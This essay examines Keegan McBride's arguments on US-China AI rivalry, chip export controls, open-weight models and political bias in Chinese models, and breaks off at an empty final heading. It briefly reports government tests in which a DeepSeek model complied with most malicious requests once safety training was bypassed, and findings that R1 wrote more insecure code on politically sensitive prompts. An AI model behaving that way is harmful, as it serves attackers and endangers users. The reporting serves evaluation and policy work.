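# Keegan McBride on AI geopolitics and the competition between democratic and authoritarian technology

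## Keegan McBride and the US–China contest over AI

Keegan McBride is a researcher on technology, government and geopolitics who has written since 2023 about the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). His main concern is whose AI systems other countries will adopt, because he thinks technology spreads its supplier's political values. He writes against the background of US restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022, and China's Digital Silk Road, under which it has built telecoms networks, data centres and other digital infrastructure abroad for about a decade.

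### Career and posts

McBride comes from Washington State and took an MSc and a PhD at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, a country known for running most of its public services online. McBride then held a postdoctoral post at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance in Berlin, according to the profile *Dr. Keegan McBride* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. McBride's early research was on how governments use computers. The University of Oxford's page *Dr Keegan McBride* lists publications including a 2018 study of why Estonia, a leader in online government, lagged in publishing its data, and a 2019 report on AI in the public sector.

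McBride then became a lecturer in AI, government and policy at the Oxford Internet Institute and directed its MSc course. That post has ended, though several profiles still list it. By August 2025 McBride was a senior policy advisor at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the former British prime minister's organisation for advising governments. The most recent biography is in *Tech Geopolitics* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's notice for a talk on 1 June 2026. It gives McBride's current title as TBI's Director for Science and Technology Policy and lists fellowships at CNAS, the Hertie centre and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank in Washington.

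### Main texts

Most of McBride's writing on AI and geopolitics is short commentary for policymakers. Much of it appeared in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security.

- July 2023: *Regulation is Not Enough*, in Just Security, on technological leadership, ownership of AI's physical infrastructure and the role of private companies.
- 6 June 2024: *Open Source AI*, in Just Security, on freely downloadable AI models as a matter of national security.
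- 7 November 2024: *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, in Just Security, written with the policy analyst Dean W. Ball after reports that Chinese military researchers had used an American model.
- February 2025: *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek*, a Just Security podcast with the researchers Lauren Wagner and Lennart Heim, on a Chinese company's new models.
- 19 April 2025: *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025), a co-written article for RealClearDefense on American and Chinese strategy.
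- 25 April 2025: *Shaping the World's AI Future*, in Just Security, on what makes AI systems spread internationally.
- 21 August 2025: *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview with Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, on open models.
- 24 November 2025: *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, on AI in government.
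- 19 January 2026: *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), a TBI paper on how much of its AI a country needs to control.

The TBI paper has five authors: Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, McBride, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander (Tony Blair Institute, *AI isolationism would be a mistake*, press release). It is therefore weaker evidence of McBride's own opinions than his November 2025 essay, which he wrote alone. In February 2026, TBI published a companion paper on open-source AI for middle powers, meaning countries such as Britain and Japan that are influential but cannot match the United States or China. Its lead author is Guy Ward-Jackson (Tony Blair Institute, *Open-source AI critical for middle powers' global standing*, 2026), and its conclusions are the institute's. The Oxford talk of June 2026 also covered middle powers and the scenarios their leaders might plan for.

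### Compute, training and open weights

The AI models discussed here consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token, then the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions.

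Both take compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia, which has them manufactured in Taiwan. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations needed for training at

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text thus takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in realistic use and would need about 500 years. Ten thousand of them would need about 18 days. Developers therefore need many chips, and fast connections between them because the chips constantly exchange results during training.

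Inference takes far less compute per use than training, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which one chip can do in a fraction of a second. But at a billion such answers a day, the model would use as much compute in 45 days as its training did. A country that wants to use AI widely must therefore own a great many chips or rent them from others, even if it never trains a model.

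A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Its developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, or publish them. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and the French company Mistral and the Emirati developers of Falcon did the same. McBride and Ball use these three examples to explain the term "open-weight". Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own hardware. The developer then cannot monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safety features. McBride usually calls these models "open source", although a stricter definition of that term also requires developers to publish the training code and information about the data.

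China's best-known open-weight families are Qwen, from the internet company Alibaba, and DeepSeek, from a start-up of the same name. DeepSeek's release of a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025 drew wide attention in Washington. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more inference. Just Security introduced the podcast on the subject by describing models that rivalled American ones "at a fraction of the cost". The best-known cost figure, about $5.6 million, covers only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. On 8 April 2025 several committees of the US House of Representatives held hearings that examined R1 and China's AI capabilities. McBride's article in Just Security later that month took these hearings as its starting point.

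### The Digital Silk Road

The Digital Silk Road is the digital branch of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of railways, ports, power stations and other projects abroad. China began the initiative in 2013 and added the digital branch in 2015. The Digital Silk Road has no single budget or membership list. Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE sign contracts with foreign governments and operators, often with loans from Chinese state banks, and Chinese officials count the resulting projects as part of the initiative.

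*America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, which the R Street Institute republished, lists the projects, which range from telecoms networks and data centres to smart cities. A smart-city system typically connects cameras, traffic sensors and municipal databases to a control room, where software can recognise number plates or faces and send out police or repair crews. McBride wrote in Just Security that by 2024 China was having "substantial success" in selling versions that include AI. His July 2023 article adds undersea cables, which carry most internet traffic between continents, and notes that Chinese telecoms companies were putting data centres mainly where Western providers had little presence. None of these articles gives a number of contracts or a sum of money, so they are better evidence of the kinds of project than of their scale.

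The infrastructure matters for AI because models run in data centres and reach their users over networks. A government that already buys both from a Chinese company can add a Chinese AI service with little new construction. The United States and its allies have opposed Chinese cable projects. The US government has also declared Huawei and ZTE national security risks and limited their access to the American market.

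### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Export controls forbid the sale of specified goods abroad or require a government licence for it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for advanced chips. Its authority extends to many chips made in other countries, including Taiwan, because their manufacture depends on American technology.

On 7 October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia continued selling to China legally with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing performance but had slower connections. DeepSeek reported training the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s. Chinese demand was large.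 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought $1 billion worth of hardware after the 2022 rules, according to McBride's 2023 article.

BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test and relied on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and the H100 and H800 score about 15,800. A further test, of performance relative to the chip's area, extended the requirement to some smaller chips. BIS also applied the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, to make it harder for buyers there to pass chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory. Inference depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was much better suited to running models than to training them.

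The Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to regulate exports of advanced AI technology. Earlier controls had focused on China and countries through which chips might reach it, but the Diffusion Rule covered the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

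| Tier | Countries | What buyers there could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Chips in any quantity |
| 2 | Most other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | A national allowance equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025–2027, with further routes for small orders and approved companies |
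| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under a US arms embargo | Practically none, as BIS would presume refusal |

BIS set the Tier 2 allowance at 790 million units of total processing performance, or 50,000 H100s at 15,800 units per chip. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards it. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's allowance. Cloud companies from Tier 1 countries could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in Tier 2, provided they placed no more than 7 per cent of their AI compute in any one Tier 2 country and no more than a quarter outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. Companies from Tier 2 countries could apply for a separate authorisation, which allowed up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.

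The same rule introduced the first licence requirement for model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the figure in the example above, and exempted open-weight models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The older controls on China remained.

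Policy on China changed several times in the following months. In April 2025 the administration had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed, as a condition, to pay the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. The approval met political resistance in Washington, a subject of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) podcast *H20 Export Dispute and Industry Responses to the EU AI Code*. Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from buying the chip.

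On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. It now reviews applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits.

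All these measures governed the sale and movement of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in a data centre outside China and use them over the internet.

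## What McBride means by democratic and authoritarian AI

McBride divides the countries competing over digital technology into two groups. On the Just Security podcast in February 2025, he described a liberal, democratic West and an authoritarian alliance that includes Russia and China, each trying to set the rules for the world's future digital systems. He calls the order he thinks China wants "techno-authoritarian". He doesn't formally define the term, but his examples are censorship, surveillance and state control of information. He says less about the democratic side, and the only value he named on the podcast was freedom of speech. Both labels describe the political system of the country that supplies the technology, regardless of who uses it.

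### The argument in four steps

1. AI will become basic infrastructure. McBride wrote in Just Security in June 2024 that the world would depend on open AI models as it already depends on Linux, a free operating system, and Python, a programming language.
2. Whoever builds infrastructure shapes its rules, because later developers and users have to work with the builder's choices.
3. Builders put their political values into what they build.
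4. A world that runs on Chinese AI would therefore favour authoritarian norms.

There is good evidence that AI builders and their governments gain power over users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street's *Model Panic*. Governments have less power over open-weight models, since they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* describes a slower influence called the "Beijing Effect", in which countries that install Chinese networks and surveillance tools under the Digital Silk Road also adopt Chinese approaches to regulation.

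The claim about values makes this a contest between political systems. Without it, the United States and China would still compete for markets and leverage, but other countries would have no political reason to prefer American technology. On the podcast, McBride called his preference for Western builders a "gut feeling". The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) suggests that a model could carry political values through small design choices, which could lead it to present China favourably and the United States unfavourably without repeating any official propaganda.

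### The history of the internet

McBride's main historical evidence is the internet. In the June 2024 article, he recalls that many people in the West in the 1990s expected access to information to bring down authoritarian governments. President Bill Clinton predicted in 1997 that greater openness would make it harder for China's government "to stand in the way". China adopted the internet but steadily tightened its rules on what people could see online. McBride concludes that the internet entrenched authoritarian rule.

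He expects the same of AI. On the podcast, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, asked him whether the Communist Party would keep letting companies publish models that might undermine it. McBride replied that people had once compared controlling the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall, but authoritarian governments had used it to watch their citizens more closely. He saw no sign that AI would turn out differently.

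This history shows that a determined government can control a technology developed abroad. It also counts against the claim that builders' values spread with their products. Americans designed the internet with open protocols and no central authority, but China still turned it into a tool of censorship. Drexel (2026) calls the internet a cautionary tale for this reason in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. A democracy could presumably remake a Chinese AI model in the same way.

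McBride's claim can still hold if AI carries its developers' political views more directly than the internet does. Training shapes a language model's answers, so developers can put political views into it more directly than into a network protocol. China also had the engineers, money and officials to remake the internet, and many buyers of digital systems lack those resources.

### State capacity and the three scenarios

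In his November 2025 essay on that capacity, McBride argues that discussion of AI rivalry concentrates on compute, energy, talent and capital and neglects bureaucracy. Officials have to plan large projects, such as doubling a country's power generation, and manage an economy that AI disrupts. Governments that use AI well will make better decisions faster, which he thinks will matter for defence. They can also spread their systems and standards abroad, as early investors in online government did. A 2025 Just Security article on the American and Chinese AI action plans similarly concluded that the capacity to deliver would matter more than ideology.

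The essay makes the idea of authoritarian infrastructure more concrete. Infrastructure here includes the systems a state uses to identify people, exchange their records and deliver services. What those systems let officials see and do would reflect political values. McBride names four players competing to design them.

| Player | Strengths, according to McBride | Weaknesses, according to McBride |
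|---|---|---|
| United States | The leading models, with the capital and compute to train them | No clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy; a federal structure and public limits on what government may do |
| China | Effective digital government, many open models, experience in exporting smart cities | Restricted access to American chips |
| European Union | Shared digital identity and data systems, and standards that other countries copy | No competitive AI companies of its own; dependence on American technology |
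| India | Digital services for its whole population, built on open tools that developing countries have adopted | No leading AI models of its own |

He then sketches three futures. In the first, the European Union becomes a digital power, the United States modernises its own government, and they export shared systems that limit China's influence. In the second, the United States withdraws from its global commitments and keeps its best models closed. Europe and India, "possibly alongside China", then offer other governments open-source systems that are less advanced but quick to adopt. In the third, the United States withdraws or invests too little, Europe falls short, and China builds the infrastructure for most of the world's digital governments. McBride writes that this world would lean towards authoritarian values but probably also be "highly effective and efficient". He does not say how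 likely each future is.

The concession is important because it separates effective government from democratic government. McBride also writes that China's digital government has high public support because of the safety it provides. A ministry in another country that wants shorter queues and less crime could therefore have sound reasons to choose a Chinese system, and a warning about values would not give it a working alternative. The scenario in which Europe and India work with China also fits poorly with dividing the world into two camps.

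### Political bias in Chinese models

Chinese law gives some support to the claim about values. Drexel notes that it requires AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", so developers have a legal reason to train for political conformity. Testing would be needed to show how much of that conformity reaches foreign users.

Heim raised two doubts on the podcast. First, he thought models were easy to replace. If Meta released a better one than DeepSeek's, researchers and companies would quickly switch. Data centres, power supplies, 5G networks and phones are much harder to replace, and a country that uses Chinese ones may adopt Chinese models too. Second, he said most of DeepSeek's censorship happened in its hosted service, where a filter can block an answer after the model has produced it. Someone who downloads the weights avoids that filter, although Heim thought the model itself had some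 bias too.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, measured the bias that remains in the weights. In autumn 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, as Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The article adds that the weights ran locally, so the bias appears to be in the model itself.

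In November 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model agreed on average with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points. The share was about 7 per cent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since the DeepSeek test, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

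These results confirm that downloaded models carry some political bias, but the bias varies by language, which weakens McBride's case. He is concerned about exports, and customers in Latin America or the Middle East would mostly use Kimi in the languages where CAISI found the least bias, though Chinese speakers abroad are more exposed to it.

However, both tests concentrated on China, and counting talking points would miss the subtle slant that the Carnegie Endowment describes. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports wider effects. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the party considers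 sensitive.

The same article says CAISI has found that the bias deepens with every new Chinese model and in every language. CAISI's results up to December 2025 do not show this. The most censored Chinese model it had tested by then was DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May 2025, rather than the newer V3.1 or Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's July report on another Chinese model, contains no censorship score.

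Developers can also remove some of the bias. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a smaller model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. It then tested both models on 152 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair about China, and had models from four American laboratories judge the answers. DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model said the evidence showed they existed. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, cautions that CTGT studied only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. A government that installs a Chinese model unchanged would not get this benefit.

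The bias in downloaded models is real, but it is mostly small in languages other than Chinese and can at least sometimes be removed. It therefore only weakly supports the claim that Chinese models will spread authoritarian norms. McBride's case is stronger for networks and data centres, where Heim expects buyers to stay with their supplier.

### Suppliers and uses

The effect of a camera network on citizens depends on who runs it and under what laws. A city with independent courts may use Chinese cameras to manage traffic, while a police state may use American software to follow dissidents. Under McBride's labels, which are based on the supplier's country, the city's cameras would count as authoritarian technology and the police state's software as democratic.

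American companies work with authoritarian governments. In May 2025 OpenAI offered to help other countries build on "democratic AI rails", which it contrasted with "authoritarian versions of AI", according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025). McMahon, in *Partnering with an Authoritarian Regime*, points out that OpenAI's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which the US State Department classes as authoritarian. She asks whether adapting ChatGPT for such a government would simply make censorship more efficient. Drexel adds that American companies were indispensable in building China's surveillance and censorship systems. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) says that American companies' conduct abroad often accommodates or even supports techno-authoritarianism.

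After Chinese military researchers used one of Meta's Llama models, McBride and Ball argued in Just Security that this was no reason to restrict open models, because the model dated from early 2023 and China already had domestic models as good as the American ones. Their argument is reasonable as an answer about military risk, but the episode also shows that an authoritarian army can use an American model without becoming more democratic.

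McBride's advice to exporters blurs the distinction further. In a September 2024 Just Security article, *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*, he and the technology policy researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt recommended that American developers support neglected languages and align their systems with "local customs and norms". That would probably help sales, but a model that follows local norms will do little to promote free speech in a country without it.

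McBride could reply that a supplier's country matters on average. He and Kayla Blomquist wrote in Just Security in April 2025 that adoption would determine whose "approaches, values, and standards" shape technology for decades. To test whether the supplier's country matters, a researcher would have to compare how similar governments use Chinese and American systems. McBride's articles contain no such comparison.

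### Criticism of the race

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. AI products also have weak network effects, which means a model does not become much more useful to one customer because others use it, so customers can switch when a cheaper or better model appears.

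McBride partly agrees with this. He and Blomquist wrote that being first rarely brings lasting market leadership and that wide adoption matters more. This answers the point about a finish line, but it makes easy switching a bigger problem for him, because if customers can change models at will, China's popularity today gives it little hold over them later. His best answer is again the physical infrastructure.

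Arbel and Tokson worry most about safety. They argue that a race rewards developers for cutting corners, and that each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more. McBride addresses this only indirectly. He and Blomquist want the United States to spend more on evaluating models and reducing their risks, because foreign customers will adopt systems they trust. That gives companies a commercial reason to be cautious, but it does not stop two governments from seeing each other's investment as a threat. In June 2024 McBride was more concerned that safety rules for open models would help China.

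Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* challenges the usual account of China's aims. China's main national AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that many in Washington see as the goal of the race. It focuses on using AI across industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. McBride also describes China as betting on widespread use of AI, so this criticism applies less to him than to those who see a race to AGI. It does count against an article republished by the R Street Institute, in which McBride and his co-author say that China wants a "techno-authoritarian global order". A plan for domestic growth is poor evidence of that aim, though it does not rule it out.

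Drexel accepts that the rivalry is partly about values but finds that Americans disagree about how to advance theirs through AI. Some expect American values to spread automatically if the United States wins the technical competition. Others want developers to build those values into products deliberately, and others put their hopes in international rules. Drexel thinks Washington pays too much attention to technical dominance and has not convincingly explained what democratic AI would do for citizens.

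The values also change with the government. President Biden's executive order on AI emphasised principles including privacy, civil rights and equal treatment, according to Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*. President Trump rescinded it, and his AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks, as Arbel and Tokson report.

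McBride shares some of Drexel's criticism. In his bureaucracy essay, he writes that the United States lacks a clear vision of AI in government, and he urges each side to lead by example and transform its own administration first. He does not describe what would make an AI-enabled bureaucracy democratic, such as a citizen's right to see a record or appeal an automated decision.

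## Export controls and the spread of American AI

McBride thinks a country gains more from having its AI widely used than from building the best model first. This shapes his view of export controls, because keeping American models ahead does not by itself lead other countries to adopt them.

### Adoption and being first

In their April 2025 article in Just Security, McBride and Blomquist based the case for adoption on the history of earlier technologies but gave no examples. They were also unsure whether the American strategy of control or the Chinese strategy of wide deployment would win.

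The Carnegie Endowment explains in more detail how adoption could bring power: foreign customers' payments fund further research, and a supplier whose standards are already in use has more say in other governments' rules. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, and Kevin Frazier make a similar case in Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), although they focus on adoption in American schools, factories and armed forces.

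Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, instead ranks the capability of models above their adoption at home or abroad. The company expects the most capable models to attract the most users and to have the largest military effects. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the developers of the browser Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Had a Chinese company built such a model first, China's government could have used it to attack American infrastructure, even if the model had very few users.

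But it may not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look. McBride's claim is therefore more convincing for the systems that businesses and governments use every day than for cyber warfare, where a lead of a few months could matter a lot.

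### Quality, reach and adaptability

McBride and Blomquist name three attributes that help an AI system spread.

- **Quality** is what the system can do and how reliably it does it. They include the testing that allows a buyer to check a supplier's claims.
- **Reach** is how widely people can obtain and use the system. It depends on data centres and networks, and on whether the system works with the technology a country already has.
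- **Adaptability** is how well the system works in different languages, cultures and settings. Open models do well here because users can modify them, though the authors accept that this has security costs.

An agriculture ministry might want an assistant to answer a million questions a day from farmers who speak several languages. Each question, with its supporting text, would have 1,000 tokens, and each answer would have 500. The ministry could pay to use a closed American model over the internet or download an open-weight Chinese one.

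The American model is probably better at hard problems, but general rankings are a poor guide to how well a model gives crop advice in a local language. The ministry would have to test both models on real questions, and it should also test their security. Anthropic reports that, in tests by the US government's CAISI, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safety training. Similar American models complied with 8 per cent.

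The American model is easier to adopt for a ministry without a data centre, since it needs only a contract and an internet connection. But Washington can cut off access, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

The Chinese model is not necessarily cheaper. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its best model. The ministry would pay $7,000 a day, or about $2.6 million a year. GPT-6.1 Sol, an American model, costs the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. The ministry would save more by running a smaller open-weight model. By the rule of thumb for inference, a model with 30 billion parameters would keep about three H100 chips busy around the clock. In practice, the ministry would need several times that many, because farmers would not spread their questions evenly through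 the day and chips run less efficiently when they generate text.

The Chinese model would be easier for the ministry to adapt. The ministry could train it further on its own farming records and keep farmers' data in the country. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4. The Carnegie Endowment is unsure how much of this difference is real rather than marketing.

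A ministry with engineers and chips could reasonably choose the Chinese model, and one without them would find the American service easier. The three attributes are a useful checklist for a buyer, but McBride and Blomquist do not explain how to weigh them against each other. "Reach" is also a partly circular explanation of adoption, because they define it to include how widely people have adopted the system.

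### Open models

McBride's case for open models predates this framework. In June 2024 he argued in Just Security that Western restrictions had helped push China towards open source. Chinese companies wanted technology that foreign governments could not withhold, so they developed open operating systems and invested in RISC-V, an open design for processors. He acknowledged that China's contributions to open source had already been growing for some years, so the restrictions were only one cause. A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights, since foreign users then supply their own computing power.

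In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used a Llama model. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models. McBride and Ball replied in Just Security that the model was old and that keeping weights private would not keep a model's abilities secret, because competitors can train on its answers. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, sometimes identified itself as Claude. A government that tried to block every such route would end up keeping American AI from the whole world, and China would take much of the market.

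Their reply would be weaker if an American company released an open-weight model far ahead of anything China had.

McBride was right that China could win this market, but American restrictions do not seem to be the main reason. The Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models, yet American models have fallen behind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. On the Just Security podcast, McBride blamed warnings about the dangers of open source for a "chilling effect" on American companies. Commercial choices probably mattered too, since companies that sell access to a closed model have little reason to give it away.

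### McBride's view of chip controls

On the Just Security podcast in February 2025, McBride supported the controls on chips, saying they would help protect the American lead. He argued that China's progress did not prove the controls had failed, because for a long time they had not kept advanced chips out of China. The rules had exceptions, he said, Nvidia designed new products to avoid them, smuggling was easy, and the government was six months to a year late in updating the rules.

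McBride considered the Diffusion Rule an improvement in many ways, though he disliked the message it sent to allies. He expected China to keep producing good models for another year or two, but thought it would "struggle to diffuse" them abroad if the United States enforced strict controls and its allies agreed. Later in the conversation, he said China would be able to use its own chips for inference as production increased. If so, even strict controls would only delay the spread of Chinese models abroad.

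Two months later, in the article republished by the R Street Institute, McBride and his co-author described China's AI industry as "exploding, not slowing", despite ever tighter controls. They again blamed smuggling and poor enforcement. They wrote that China still had the computing power it needed and would probably soon be able to produce it domestically. They asked the administration to explain its controls better but did not ask it to repeal them.

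This is mainly a change of emphasis. In September 2024, McBride and Mittelsteadt had already argued in Just Security against a strategy that put controls first. They mentioned smuggling, redesigned chips and China's growing investment in its own factories. They mainly opposed new controls on software, which is easy to copy and hard to identify. They accepted using existing powers against AI that could help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon.

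McBride's tone about China's prospects changed between February and April. In February he stressed that strict controls would hold back the spread of Chinese AI, and by April he and his co-author described that spread as already under way. The two statements are compatible because the February forecast depended on strict enforcement. Washington has since dropped the Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of the H200, so the forecast has not yet had a fair test.

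### The case for tighter controls

Heim argued on the Just Security podcast that the effect of export controls appears when a country tries to train several excellent models, run many experiments or serve a very large number of users. People miss this effect when they compare only the best models, because a country with few chips can still concentrate them on one model that matches up well against American ones. In his example, China might have one good model with 10 million users while the United States and its partners had five competitive companies serving billions. Soon after releasing R1, DeepSeek stopped accepting new users without a Chinese phone number, which Heim took as a sign that it lacked computing power.

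If Heim is right, export controls should matter more in the contest over adoption that McBride describes than in a race to build the best model. They could also limit the data centres China builds abroad. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies serve their home market with American chips, which frees Chinese-made chips for export to poorer countries. By this reasoning, selling H200s to China could indirectly help the Digital Silk Road.

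Heim's argument applies less to open-weight models. The agriculture ministry in the example above would run a Chinese model on chips it bought or rented itself, so a chip shortage in China would not affect it. Controls could still slow development of the next model.

Anthropic wants to slow that development too. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and blocked Chinese companies from using chips in foreign data centres and from training on American models' answers without permission. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these restrictions because it sells closed models that compete with Chinese ones.

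Anthropic and McBride both attribute China's progress to loopholes in export controls. That may well be correct, but it makes the value of the controls hard to judge, because supporters can credit them when China falls behind and blame poor enforcement when it catches up.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of AI tests and looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, which also combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from those with private ones.

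| Source | Models and tests | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public tests | 4–6 months |
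| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private tests | 8–10 months |

The gap is probably larger on private tests because developers cannot train on the questions, even by accident. Raschka's figures also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real American lead may be longer.

All these gaps are shorter than the one Anthropic hopes for. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. The lag of leading Chinese models at release had not grown after almost two more years of controls. But the loopholes in those controls were still open. Alibaba and ByteDance, for instance, were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

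The US government began to close this route on 16 November 2026, when BIS released a rule on remote access to chips. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost its overseas chips entirely.

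Raschka's gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. If Moonshot's next model came six months after K3.1 Pro, the gap would reach about eight months just before its release. With a year between models, it would reach about 14 months, which is within Anthropic's range. Another Chinese company could close the gap sooner, though the rule would affect its chips too. The forecast somewhat supports the case for enforcement, but it covers only one company and the rule is only weeks old.

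### How widely people use Chinese models

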